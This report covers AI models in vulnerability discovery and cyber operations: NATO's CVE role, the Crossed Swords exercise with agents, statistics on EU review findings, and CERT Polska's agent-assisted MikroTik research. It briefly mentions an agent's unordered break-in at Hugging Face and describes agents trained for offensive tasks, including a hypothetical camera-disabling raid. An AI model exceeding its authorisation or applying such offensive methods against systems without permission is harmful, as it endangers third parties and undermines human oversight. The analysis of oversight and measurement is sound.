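The time to fix should be measured up to the point when the repaired version is working on NATO's own machines. NCIA has been working on this part separately, through a project to track its equipment and software, identify new vulnerabilities and keep systems patched. At the end of 2025 the project was still being implemented, and NCIA was trying to raise the vendor's performance to the level the agency needed.

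NATO would also need figures from before it had the models, because a short repair time might instead be due to the new patching system, extra staff or an easier set of flaws.

NCIA already publishes results of this kind for its ordinary services. In 2025 its incident resolution rate was 92%, against a target of 80%. NATO has good reason not to publish a list of open security flaws, but a yearly total of fixed flaws, with the median repair time, would help an attacker very little.

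### Numbering NATO's own flaws

Some evidence may eventually appear in the public CVE catalogue. In August 2026, NCIA (2026) announced that its Cyber Security Centre had become a CVE Numbering Authority, which allows it to assign the catalogue's identifiers to "eligible vulnerabilities within the NATO enterprise".

ENISA confirmed the appointment. It has been a "Root" in the CVE programme since November 2025, so it recruits, trains and supports numbering authorities and helps ensure they follow the rules. Twenty authorities now come under ENISA, including 12 it brought in itself and eight that transferred from MITRE, the American nonprofit that handles the programme's daily work. NCIA comes under ENISA only within the CVE programme, and this does not put NATO's networks under EU supervision.

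Suppose an agent helps NCIA's staff find a flaw in a planning tool that the agency wrote and several allied armies also use. The Centre can now assign the flaw a number without asking another authority, and publish the record once a fix is ready. Each army's technicians can then search for that number and check whether their copy needs the fix. NCIA expects its new role to make tracking more consistent and help it share information promptly with trusted partners.

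The role probably covers far fewer flaws than NATO might find. CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities* compares the Centre with AISLE, an AI security company that joined at the same time and can assign numbers only to flaws in its own products. AISLE says it has disclosed hundreds of flaws in widely used open-source software, but it coordinated each disclosure through the authority responsible for that project. If NATO's staff found a flaw in a commercial router, they would normally have to do the same, and the public record might not show NATO's involvement.

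The catalogue is also for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. A flaw in a secret system might never appear there. A badly chosen setting on a single NATO server would not appear either, because the mistake is in that installation rather than in the software. Records from the Centre would therefore give a minimum count of the flaws it has dealt with, not a total.

The appointment came three months before OpenAI's announcement, and neither NCIA's statement nor ENISA's mentions the company, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's models have found anything for NATO. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief operations officer, does cite frontier AI's effect on finding and exploiting flaws as a reason to build stronger systems for handling them. One older reason is that the CVE programme nearly shut down in April 2025, according to CyberScoop, before a last-minute contract extension kept it going for another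 11 months.

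## The Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn

More than 250 people from over 40 countries trained for cyber operations at the Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn, Estonia, from 2 to 6 November 2026. CCDCOE, the research and training centre in the same city, organises the exercise every year. This year participants used Daybreak to build AI agents. OpenAI's announcement presents the exercise alongside NCIA's daily use of OpenAI's models.

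*NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords” Just Days Before Major* (Mark, 2026) quotes at length a CCDCOE press release that describes training at two levels. Commanders practise managing offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, while specialists practise the technical work. Both learn to coordinate with "kinetic activities", meaning physical military action such as a raid or an air strike, so the centre combined Crossed Swords with a special forces exercise. The article, which Mark reposted from another blog, also links the exercise to later computer outages, but the only evidence for this is the dates.

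The participants in Crossed Swords are listed as cyber operators, threat hunters, digital forensics specialists and special forces units. Threat hunters look for intruders already inside a network.

### Soldiers and keyboards

The 2017 edition shows how the cyber and ground operations support each other. Participants had to regain control of a military system, Federal Times reported, and part of the mission was to retrieve electronic equipment and data storage devices. In a mission like that, analysts can tell soldiers which room to search, and the soldiers can bring back a disk that nobody could reach over the network.

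Lauri Luht, who directed the centre's technical exercises in 2020, said the main task was to understand how the different disciplines coordinate. He did not expect participants to succeed at everything, according to CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords reached new levels of multinational and interdisciplinary cooperation* (2020).

The exercise began as a fairly simple technical workshop and later added leadership training, legal questions and joint operations, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command that works on the alliance's future capabilities. By 2025 it had about 240 participants and two cyber headquarters, with legal advisers and information operations staff. Dall and Hladky, who directed that edition, describe it in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025). That year's exercise also tested ideas from recent wars, including a framework for civilian volunteers who join a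 cyber conflict and a digital version of the Red Cross emblem to mark systems that attackers must leave alone.

Spider's Web says the 2026 scenario was a simulated conflict, but neither that article nor Сучу's describes the opposing sides or their targets. Dall and Hladky drew on real geopolitical developments for the 2025 scenario, and this year's organisers may have done the same.

### A modest trial in 2025

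CCDCOE's 2025 experiment with AI was small. Dall and Hladky used freely available language models on the centre's own server, which had limited computing power. The models helped with planning and had access to the scenario, descriptions of the countries in it, NATO's planning directive and NATO's doctrine for cyber operations. When a planner asked a question, the software searched these documents for relevant passages and gave them to the model with the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

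Participants planned first without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report that the models could produce in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, but that checking the output and noticing gaps took expertise. Their slides contain no scores. The order of the trial also favoured the AI, since the planners already knew the scenario by their second attempt. Sarjakivi avoided that problem in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* by comparing an agent with separate human experts at planning defensive operations.

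The 2026 exercise needed more supervision than the 2025 trial because an agent with access to tools can act on its own bad answer, whereas a bad answer from a planning assistant wastes somebody's time.

### How to build an agent for an exercise

Spider's Web reports that Crossed Swords had a separate training track on AI agents for the first time in 2026. Participants built agents, ran them and assessed how they performed. The exercise environment included Daybreak and models that ran locally.

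The published accounts do not cover how the teams built their agents, but the general method is well known. In a hypothetical exercise, soldiers have to enter a warehouse at 2 a.m., and a cyber team has to switch off the cameras for ten minutes.

The team first writes down the goal, which is to turn the cameras off at 2:00 and back on at 2:10, and the limits, such as not touching the fire alarm. The team then chooses the agent's tools. A network scanner and a code editor might be enough, and the agent doesn't need an email account. The agent works in a practice network of machines that the organisers have set up for the exercise and separated from real systems. If it mistakes a real company's server for its target, the connection should fail.

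The agent may explore the practice network on its own but must ask before changing anything. It reports that it has found the cameras' control page and a way to log in. A team member checks that the address belongs to the warehouse and, because it is only 1:40, tells the agent to wait. The software logs every command and approval. Afterwards the team can run the agent another 20 times and count how often the cameras shut off on schedule, how often the agent tried something forbidden and how often a person had to step in.

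Only some of these parts appear in the accounts of the real exercise by Spider's Web, Сучу and Fox and Lion:

| Part of an agent's set-up | Invented exercise | Reported for Crossed Swords 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cameras off for ten minutes | Agents worked on exercise tasks, but no account describes one |
| Tools | Scanner and code editor | Daybreak and local models, with no list of other tools |
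| Practice network | Separate machines for the exercise | An exercise environment, with no details of its boundaries |
| Human approval | Before any change | Organisers stressed human oversight, with no details of who approved what |
| Log | Every command and approval | Participants evaluated the agents, which normally requires a record |

"Human oversight" can mean different things. A person who approves each of 100 commands has close control, but the work is slow and she may stop reading by the sixtieth. If she approves only the plan, the agent works faster but chooses more of the steps itself. Dall and Hladky wanted AI to speed up military decisions while keeping a human in the loop. It is easy to do both when a model drafts a planning document, but harder when it is working through a network. The organisers' emphasis on oversight is welcome, but readers cannot judge how much control people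 had without details of the approval points.

The boundary of the practice network matters just as much. No user had ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, which is a reason to have strong technical barriers as well as instructions to the agent. Daybreak makes it harder to isolate the network completely, because OpenAI's models normally run on remote servers and the network needs at least one outside connection to reach them. With local models, the organisers could cut that connection too.

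No results from the agent track appear to be public. The three accounts contain no success rates, no count of forbidden actions, and no comparison of Daybreak with the local models, which would interest NCIA as a buyer. If figures are published, a low success rate would not necessarily mean that the track failed, since Luht's standard from 2020 suggests that participants could learn a good deal from an agent that got stuck.

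### Training for attack, and the case that it is defence

Kovacs (2026) writes in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the centre integrated Daybreak into "offensive cyber operations training". OpenAI describes its work with NATO and its allies as defence. Its announcement refers to "trusted defenders" and "authorized security work", and gives examples such as reviewing software and testing fixes. The company's cybersecurity action plan also promises broad access to "defensive tools".

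CCDCOE has been open about the exercise's offensive side. Dall and Hladky's slides end with the motto "Sharpen in Peace, Strike in Conflict". The 2023 edition trained specialists to carry out "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. In 2025 the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, called for a "wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities" (Estonian World, *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn*, 2025).

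There is a good argument that such training still serves defence, because defenders need realistic opponents to practise against, and those opponents need training. Crossed Swords prepares members of the red team, the group that plays the attacker, for Locked Shields, the centre's cyber defence exercise. A national team that has faced skilled attackers at Locked Shields should recognise their methods sooner in a real incident. The attacks at Crossed Swords harm nobody, since they take place on practice systems with the organisers' permission. Security companies similarly break into clients' networks at the clients' request.

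The comparison with a security company is limited because the company breaks in so that the client can repair the weakness. In the invented exercise, the team is practising how to switch off the warehouse's cameras during a raid. *Crossed Swords* (Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, 2019) places the Tallinn exercise within a "responsive cyber defence scenario", but the skills it lists include covert infiltration and "precision take-down". A team that learns these skills in Tallinn can also use them against a real opponent.

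Some participants serve in military units. In 2025 they included members of the 175th Cyberspace Operations Group from the US state of Maryland, according to Hoover's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*. Such units train to prepare for real operations. A government may consider an attack on an enemy's network part of its national defence, and international law sometimes permits one, but this meaning of "defence" is much broader than finding and fixing flaws.

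OpenAI's rules for Daybreak do not settle the question, because the main rule only requires users to have permission for any system they test. An attack inside the practice network complies with this rule if the organisers have agreed. The Red tier exists partly for authorised attack testing, although accounts of the exercise do not specify which tier participants used. If a unit later used the same agent through Daybreak to attack a foreign power station, it would break the rule, because the station's operator would not have given permission. A military order from the unit's own government is not the kind of authorisation the rule describes.

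The rule covers what people do with Daybreak, not what they have learned. An agent's design includes its instructions, its tools and the order in which it tries things, and a team could reuse much of this with another model. Local models were already available at the Tallinn exercise. OpenAI can refuse requests or cut off access on its own service, but not when a model runs on a military's own server.

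How much this matters depends on what the agents did. Сучу reports that participants had both offensive and defensive tasks, and Fox and Lion refers only to agents "for cyber operations". OpenAI's description is fair if the agents mostly searched logs for intruders, but "defence" is too narrow a word if they helped plan or carry out attacks. Even then, it would be wrong to claim that NATO has used Daybreak to attack anyone. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that OpenAI supplied its models to an exercise that openly includes training for offensive operations.

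### Whether these were "NATO operators"

The summary of Tucker's article says that "NATO operators" built and deployed the agents. This description is loose, because CCDCOE is outside NATO's chain of command and the people it trains mostly work for their own countries. NATO has 32 members, so if more than 40 countries took part, at least nine were outside the alliance.

NATO has long relied on individual members to volunteer offensive cyber capabilities, which remain under national control. An officer who learns to direct an AI agent in Tallinn may therefore use that skill for her own government, in an operation unrelated to NATO.

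Another organisation ran the exercise on practice systems, so it didn't test NCIA's everyday work either. It may not have contributed to NATO's 300 billion tokens a month.

### Cyber Coalition, three weeks later

NATO's own large cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition 2026, followed from 27 November to 4 December. It had more than 1,800 military and civilian participants, according to *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), in which the Ukrainian news agency UNN relays a Financial Times report. *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, cites NATO's press service for a figure of about 1,300 specialists from 29 allied countries. NCIA (2025) gave almost exactly those numbers for the previous year's exercise, so Vesti has probably repeated old figures.

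The organisers ran Cyber Coalition from Estonia, but in 2025 only about 200 of the participants were in Tallinn, according to the defence publisher Janes, and the others joined from elsewhere. NATO's Military Committee governs the exercise and Allied Command Transformation leads it, so "NATO exercise" describes Cyber Coalition better than it describes Crossed Swords.

In the 2026 scenario, an unnamed opponent attacked energy, aviation and rail systems in eastern Europe and the Balkans, using methods modelled on those of Russia's intelligence services. Participants had defended fictional states in earlier years, but this time they practised protecting systems in their own countries, with help from Ukrainian specialists. Vesti reports that they practised detecting malicious activity, judging its effect on operations, coordinating a response and restoring damaged systems.

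Neither UNN nor Vesti mentions AI agents at Cyber Coalition. UNN reports that NATO is expanding its cooperation with OpenAI and other companies, but does not connect this with the exercise. Some teams may still have used AI tools, as they now do in much ordinary security work. But there is public evidence of people building agents with Daybreak only at Crossed Swords, the smaller exercise, which also trains them to attack.

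## The EU review of 27 software projects

In November 2026 ENISA and CERT-EU published a joint report on their use of advanced AI models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as real, which means they confirmed 84 and did not confirm four. This is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's announcement, because the maintainers who judged the findings were responsible for the code and were not selling AI models.

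### How the review worked

EconoTimes attributes its account of the review to OpenAI, which cites the joint report. The agencies used frontier models from several companies. The OpenAI tools they used were models available through Daybreak and the Codex security plug-in, an add-on for the company's coding agent.

Neither EconoTimes nor Zorz names the other companies. Anthropic is a plausible guess, because Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that ENISA has access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In September, Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6* (2026) reported that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to evaluate their cyber risks. Neither article shows that Mythos found any of the 88 issues, since the agency could have tested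 the model without using it in the review.

Fox and Lion, citing the news site The Defiant, adds that the agencies tested source code rather than live applications. A review of source code misses some weaknesses and finds others that an attacker could not use on a particular site. Someone reading the code of the library's booking program can see that the reservation page lacks a check, but not that a filter in front of the library's website already blocks the trick with the page number. She also cannot see that the town's contractor never changed the administrator's default password, because that mistake exists only on the library's server. The reviewers may still have run private copies of the programs to test their suspicions, since "live applications" could mean only systems in everyday use.

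In April, CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* had already described a more ambitious experimental system for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. It consists of several AI agents, each specialised in one type of flaw. The agents read the source code, look for vulnerabilities, try to exploit them and write patches. They can also interact with a running application, and they save their discoveries in a shared store so that they can build on each other's work. CERT-EU says the system consistently found exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade software, all of which it reported to the maintainers.

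The review of the 27 projects was separate work and may have used other methods, but CERT-EU evidently had staff who had spent months learning where AI findings go wrong.

The press accounts do not explain how the agencies chose the projects, and the choice could have raised or lowered the result. Stenberg describes curl as one of the most widely scrutinised and audited codebases in the world. A model that searches such a project will find few easy flaws and may report doubtful ones instead, while almost every report on a neglected, unaudited program might be right. The agencies may also have preferred projects whose maintainers had agreed to cooperate, and those maintainers would probably have read the reports more patiently than they read reports from strangers.

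### What happens before a maintainer sees a finding

A confirmation rate covers only the findings that reach a maintainer, so it depends on the filter as well as on the model. Suppose that several models produce 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real. The reviewers first run an automatic test that tries to trigger each flaw in a private copy of the program, and experts then read whatever survives:

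| Stage (invented numbers) | Real flaws | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw findings from the models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the automatic test | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| After expert review | 84 | 4 | 95% |

Although nine in ten of the models' findings in this example are wrong, almost all of those that reach the maintainers are right. But the filter also discards 16 real flaws that the test could not trigger or the experts did not believe.

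The EU agencies very probably filtered their findings. CERT-EU warns that models can report vulnerabilities that do not exist, misjudge the severity of real ones and propose patches that cause new problems. It advises defenders to validate findings before acting on them and to keep a person involved in decisions about disclosure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the results showed the value of combining AI tools with human expertise. The press accounts do not give the number of raw findings or describe the agencies' checks, so readers cannot tell from them how often the models were right before human review.

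*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar project, a pilot by GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and its owner Microsoft. The companies started with thousands of unchecked AI findings and privately reported 99 to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. Many of the rest may have been duplicates or trivial bugs, so this does not mean that the AI was wrong 95% of the time. Because of this filtering, an accuracy rate measured on the 99 reports would reveal little about the thousands of original findings.

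### ENISA's four vulnerabilities

ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across the EU institutions. These are almost certainly different from the four issues that maintainers did not confirm in the review. ENISA's four vulnerabilities all have published fixes, and maintainers have no reason to publish a fix for a flaw they have rejected.

It is unclear whether those vulnerabilities are among the 84 confirmed issues. Zorz covers them in a separate paragraph, and EconoTimes describes the completed repairs as "alongside the broader testing of AI tools", which suggests two pieces of work. But ENISA and OpenAI's models feature in both, and software that the EU institutions rely on would be an obvious choice for an EU review.

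If the four flaws belong to the review, at least four of the 84 issues have fixes, and OpenAI's models found at least that many. If they don't, the press accounts don't show whether maintainers have fixed any of the 84. Adding the two numbers to get 88 confirmed flaws would be a mistake, because it might count the same four twice.

ENISA's result is small, but in some ways it is more useful than the 95% figure for judging OpenAI in particular. Its source names only OpenAI's models, describes the flaws as vulnerabilities, and shows that fixes exist. But it doesn't include failures, so ENISA may have reported four suspected vulnerabilities and been right about all of them, or reported 40 and been right about only four.

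### The margin of error

Another 88 issues from the same process would probably not have produced exactly 84 confirmations. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of long-run rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 84 out of 88, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 89% to 98%. The "95%" here is the conventional confidence level and is unrelated to the 95% confirmation rate.

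One standard way to calculate the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every long-run rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

|84/88 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/88)

The right-hand side is 1.96 standard deviations, the distance from the average within which about 95% of results fall. If the process were right 88.9% of the time in the long run, 88 issues would produce 78.2 confirmations on average, with a standard deviation of 2.95, and the observed 84 would be just within the limit above the average. If it were right 98.2% of the time, the average would be 86.4, and 84 would be just within the limit below it.

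This calculation assumes that the 88 issues were independent, which is doubtful. They came from at most 27 projects, an average of about 3.3 issues each if every project had some. One error in the model's analysis of how a program checks passwords could produce three wrong reports, and one strict maintainer could reject several borderline cases. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of issues per project and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a project are, usually between 0 and 1. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.3, the 88 issues contain about as much information as 52 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 86% to 99%.

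Neither interval accounts for issues that maintainers had not assessed. Suppose the agencies had sent 120 reports and 32 were still unanswered. The final rate would be 97% if all 32 were real and 70% if none were. Maintainers might answer the clearest reports first, which would make the early rate too high, or dismiss obvious nonsense first, which would make it too low. The press accounts do not give the total number of reports, so this uncertainty could be larger than the statistical one.

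The intervals also apply only to the same sort of work on similar projects. ENISA and CERT-EU presumably did not draw the 27 projects at random from all software, and their result cannot predict how well a hobbyist would do with a chatbot or what NATO gets from its tokens.

### Being right and finding everything

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of existing flaws that a search finds. The 95% figure measures precision. If the library's booking program has 20 flaws and an agent reports five, all of them real, the agent's precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. Fixing those five would not make the program safe, because 15 flaws would remain.

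The EU review's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the 27 projects contain. The 84 confirmed issues would be 84% of the total if the projects had 100 flaws before the review, but only about 8% if they had 1,000. The confirmation rate would be 95% in both cases. A cautious reviewer can raise precision at the expense of recall by reporting only the findings they are surest of.

Researchers can measure recall by planting flaws in a program or choosing one whose flaws they already know. CERT-EU cites such a test of Aardvark, the OpenAI security agent that later became Codex Security, which found 92% of the known vulnerabilities in the test projects. Planted flaws may not be as hard to find as those that years of human review have missed.

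Some results can be mistaken for measurements of recall. AISLE, the AI security company that became a CVE authority at the same time as NATO's cyber centre, found all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Those 12 are only the flaws that somebody had found by then, and OpenSSL could have many others, so the result doesn't show what share of all its flaws AISLE's system can find. Finding all 12 is still an achievement because OpenSSL is some of the most heavily audited code in existence.

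Because the EU agencies used several models, they may have the data to roughly estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Similarly, if one model finds 40 real flaws in a set of programs, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The two models together would have found 50 of them. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but language models learn from similar data and tend to find the same easy flaws, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

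### Real bugs that attackers cannot use

A confirmed issue is not necessarily a vulnerability, because a maintainer can confirm that code is wrong without agreeing that an attacker could exploit it. EconoTimes reports that maintainers confirmed "potential problems" as genuine, and Zorz reports that they confirmed "potential issues" as real.

The booking program might have a function that crashes when a visitor's name is longer than 10,000 letters. An agent could correctly report this, and the volunteers would agree that the function is badly written, but nobody can trigger the crash because another part of the program cuts every name off at 100 letters. The agent might also correctly report that an administrator can read every visitor's telephone number, which administrators are supposed to be able to do. In his slides, Stenberg describes such reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong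 about security".

Stenberg's statistics on curl for September 2026 include the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities, the share that were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and the two combined. He also tracks the rate of "slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports, which he says has stayed low. If a project received 100 reports, of which 15 were vulnerabilities, 45 were other bugs and 40 were mistakes, it could truthfully publish a confirmation rate of 15% or 60%, depending on the measure. The wording in EconoTimes and Zorz suggests that the EU's 95% is closer to the combined measure, although all 84 issues could be vulnerabilities.

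Neither account gives severity ratings for the 84 issues. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer over a network. That figure covers only flaws that had already qualified as vulnerabilities, so it does not show that 42 of the EU's 84 issues are equally dangerous.

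*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much smaller number, from research by the security firm VulnCheck. "Exploited in the wild" means that attackers have used the flaw. This is compatible with Markovic's figure, because attackers need only a few good ways in and may never use the rest. Defenders also fix some flaws before anyone can attack them. A low share of exploited flaws therefore does not prove that the others were harmless.

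### Why OpenAI cannot claim the 95%

The rate combines all the models in the review, so the rates for individual companies' models could differ widely. In an invented breakdown, maintainers confirm all 40 issues reported by one company's models, 29 of 30 from a second company's and 15 of 18 from a third's. The total is still 84 out of 88, but the companies' rates are 100%, 97% and 83%. If a company's models reported only four issues, all four could have been wrong.

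It may not be possible to attribute each issue to one company, because several models and an expert can all contribute to confirming it. Two models can find the same flaw, or one can find it and another can write the test that proves it. An expert may also spend hours turning a vague suspicion into a report that a maintainer can follow.

For a fair comparison, the agencies would have to run each model separately on the same projects, apply the same checks, and hide from the maintainers which model produced each report. They would also need about 430 assessed reports per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. The review had 88 in total. Even if the agencies published the results by company, there would probably be too few to show which supplier is better, unless one did very badly.

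### Why other AI reports do so much worse

AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVE entries in JFrog's sample, so at most 2% were genuine, almost the opposite of the EU result. All 55 entries came from a single source, so they don't show how often AI-discovered flaws are genuine in general. The EU's 88 issues also came from a single source, one pair of agencies. Both percentages mainly reflect how carefully each source worked before passing on its results.

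The difference matters most to the maintainers who have to read the reports. If each report takes four hours to assess, at the low end of Stenberg's "hours to days", the EU's 88 issues would have taken maintainers 352 hours, or 4.2 hours for each real one. A maintainer who received 55 reports of the quality JFrog found would spend 220 hours to find one real flaw.

The record of XBOW, an autonomous tool for penetration testing, falls between these extremes. CERT-EU notes that in the first half of 2025 XBOW reached first place in the US rankings of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the organisations concerned confirmed and resolved 130 of them, or about 12%. This standard is stricter than confirmation alone, because it excludes real flaws that were still awaiting repair. By the same standard, press accounts support a figure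 of only four out of 88, or about 5%, for the EU review, and only if ENISA's four vulnerabilities were part of that review. The true figure is probably higher. XBOW's 12% and the EU's 95% are not comparable because they measure success by different standards.

Incentives explain part of the gap in quality. Someone who sends AI-written reports to 50 projects in the hope of a reward loses almost nothing when 49 are wrong, because the maintainers do the checking. ENISA and CERT-EU have to work with the same maintainers again and would damage their reputations by sending bad reports. They also have staff who can tell a dangerous missing check from a harmless one. CERT-EU points out that attackers don't need to be as accurate. They can try a thousand bad ideas and need only one that works, so a tool too unreliable for honest reporting may still be useful to them.

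Even accurate reports can overwhelm a project if there are too many. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, says in Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now face an influx of relevant findings. Stenberg adds that several people run the same tools and report the same flaws, and that the reports rarely contain fixes. In April, HackerOne suspended new submissions to a reward programme for open-source software after a mix of good and bad AI reports overwhelmed the people who assess and repair flaws.

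Stakeholders consulted by ENISA (2026) raised the same concern and wanted a strategy to protect open-source maintainers from an overload of vulnerability reports. Reviewers can help by removing duplicates and sending a tested fix with each report. CERT-EU's experimental system writes a patch for every confirmed finding and can submit it to the project for approval. Reviewers can also limit the number of reports they send. The EU's 88 issues come to about three per project, which a small team can probably manage. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, six projects received 99 reports, or 16 to 17 each. At one working day per report, assessing them would take a lone maintainer more than three weeks of full-time work, even if every report is correct.

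## CERT Polska and the MikroTik router flaws

While the EU review covered 27 projects, Poland's incident response team, CERT Polska, concentrated on RouterOS, which runs on routers and wireless equipment from the Latvian company MikroTik. The team used two OpenAI models to find six vulnerabilities in the software and coordinated their disclosure. Attackers were already combining two of the flaws when the fixes came out.

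This is the best documented case in OpenAI's announcement. The main sources, both from CERT Polska, are a public warning of 5 September, *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended*, and a technical analysis of 22 September, *MikroTrick* (2026).

### OpenAI's programme for government agencies

NASK, the research institute that CERT Polska belongs to, announced on 2 July 2026 that Poland was the third country in Europe to get access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, CentrumXP reports. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) had announced a limited preview of the model in May. The model's intended uses include studying malware and checking whether a patch fixes a vulnerability, according to Spider's Web's *Polska dostała specjalną AI. Użyje ją, by nas chronić* (2026).

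NASK runs one of Poland's three national response teams. The team coordinates the response to incidents reported by local governments, digital service providers and operators of key services, so its staff would have to deal with the consequences of a security flaw in a common router.

The access came through a programme called GTAC. CERT Polska's warning gives the full name as "Government and Trust Agency Collaboration", and some press reports repeat it. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI's contract terms and CentrumXP both call the programme Government Trusted Access for Cyber. GTAC is the government branch of Trusted Access, the programme that Daybreak grew out of. Axios reported that in April, as OpenAI was opening Trusted Access to governments, it demonstrated an earlier cyber model to about 50 federal defenders in Washington. OpenAI had in mind public bodies ranging from national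 security agencies to public health systems and benefits offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

OpenAI's terms limit GTAC to approved users doing lawful, authorised defensive work. If a customer breaks the rules for trusted access and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual cap on its liability. A government body is exempt only if the law forbids it to agree to this. CERT Polska did its research on its own copies of RouterOS, but an agency that used an agent to attack somebody else's router could face a large bill.

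### How the researchers and the agents divided the work

The team began with an isolated laboratory. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ разобрал патч MikroTik за час и нашёл полный вход без пароля*, describes 40 virtual machines (simulated computers) running 24 releases of RouterOS. It also had 39 snapshots, or saved states, which the agents could use to reset a machine after a test. The researchers added rules for safe testing and documentation of how RouterOS is built.

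| Stage | AI agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Searched the selected areas | Selected the areas and supervised the search |
| Laboratory | Created and restored machines, downloaded versions | Designed the laboratory, its tools and its safety rules |
| Analysis | Compared versions, read protocol standards and compiled code | Prepared background material on RouterOS |
| Testing | Wrote scripts to show whether a suspected flaw was real | Verified the results and threw out false conclusions |
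| Impact | | Judged and documented what each flaw allowed |

The agents worked mostly from compiled software, whereas the EU agencies reviewed source code. Compiled software consists of processor instructions, which people can read only slowly. The agents used radare2 and Ghidra to translate these instructions into something closer to ordinary code. They also compared how RouterOS handled remote logins with the published standard for the protocol, because a difference may be a flaw.

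According to CERT Polska, the agents did especially well when they treated each protocol as a series of stages and tested what happened when a connection skipped a stage, repeated one or took them out of order. Programmers often check the normal order carefully and forget to check others. In the library's booking program, a visitor is supposed to enter a card number, choose a room and confirm. A tester would try to confirm before entering the card number, or to choose a room twice.

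The number of possible message orders grows quickly. If a protocol has five kinds of message, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to send five in a row with repeats allowed. Testing all of them on 24 releases would take 75,000 runs. A person would probably try a few dozen that looked promising. A script on 40 machines, at one second per run, could run them all in about half an hour. Real protocols have more variations, so somebody still has to decide which ones are worth testing.

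At least two of the six flaws are of the kind this method is good at finding. One is the first flaw in the chain that attackers used. Another is in RouterOS's service for testing connection speed, where an attacker could reach a stage that should require login, then read parts of the router's memory or make it restart.

The team then required every suspected flaw to be confirmed on a running RouterOS system, reproduced on a machine in a clean state, and tested with negative controls, which are tests that should fail if the explanation is right. For example, an agent might report that it had logged in without a password when an earlier test had left an account with no password on that machine. On a clean machine, the login would fail. A negative control might run the same script without the supposedly decisive step. If the script still got in, the agent's explanation would be wrong. Finally,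 the researchers assessed how much damage the flaw could do.

CERT Polska writes that these human tasks were the most labour-intensive parts of the project, despite the high degree of automation. The models greatly sped up the analysis and the search for ideas but did not replace the other stages. Antipov similarly summarises the later analysis, saying the agents' main advantage was their ability to run quickly through unusual states of a complicated protocol and automate work that used to take much longer.

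The need to eliminate "false conclusions" means that the models made mistakes, but neither the warning nor Antipov's summary gives the number of mistakes, the staff hours or the cost of the tokens. Another agency therefore can't use these two accounts to work out its budget. It should at least expect to pay for the laboratory before it gets any results. It can then reuse the machines and documentation in the next search, so the second flaw is likely to cost less to find than the first.

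It is also unclear how much the restricted model mattered. The warning names GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without specifying what each did. The specialised model may have written the scripts that prove a flaw, since general models more often refuse such requests, but that is a guess. In July, NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, called the new tool very useful but said that his specialists were no less effective without it and that a human always checks the result. The published accounts of the MikroTik project don't show whether he was right about effectiveness, because they don't compare the project with a similar search by people working without the models.

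### From the first attacks to the public warning

CERT Polska says the attacks on routers began no later than 2 September. On 3 September MikroTik released fixed versions for several branches of RouterOS and urged users to install them. It also sent a push notification to users of its phone app, which it had never done before. MikroTik withheld the details of the flaws to give users time to update.

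Some of the fixes were for flaws that Sławomir Rozbicki of CERT Polska had found and reported privately. The team had planned to publish its findings together with the update, but MikroTik released the new versions sooner than the team expected. The team then compared them with the old versions to see whether MikroTik had fixed all the reported flaws, and noticed changes unrelated to them.

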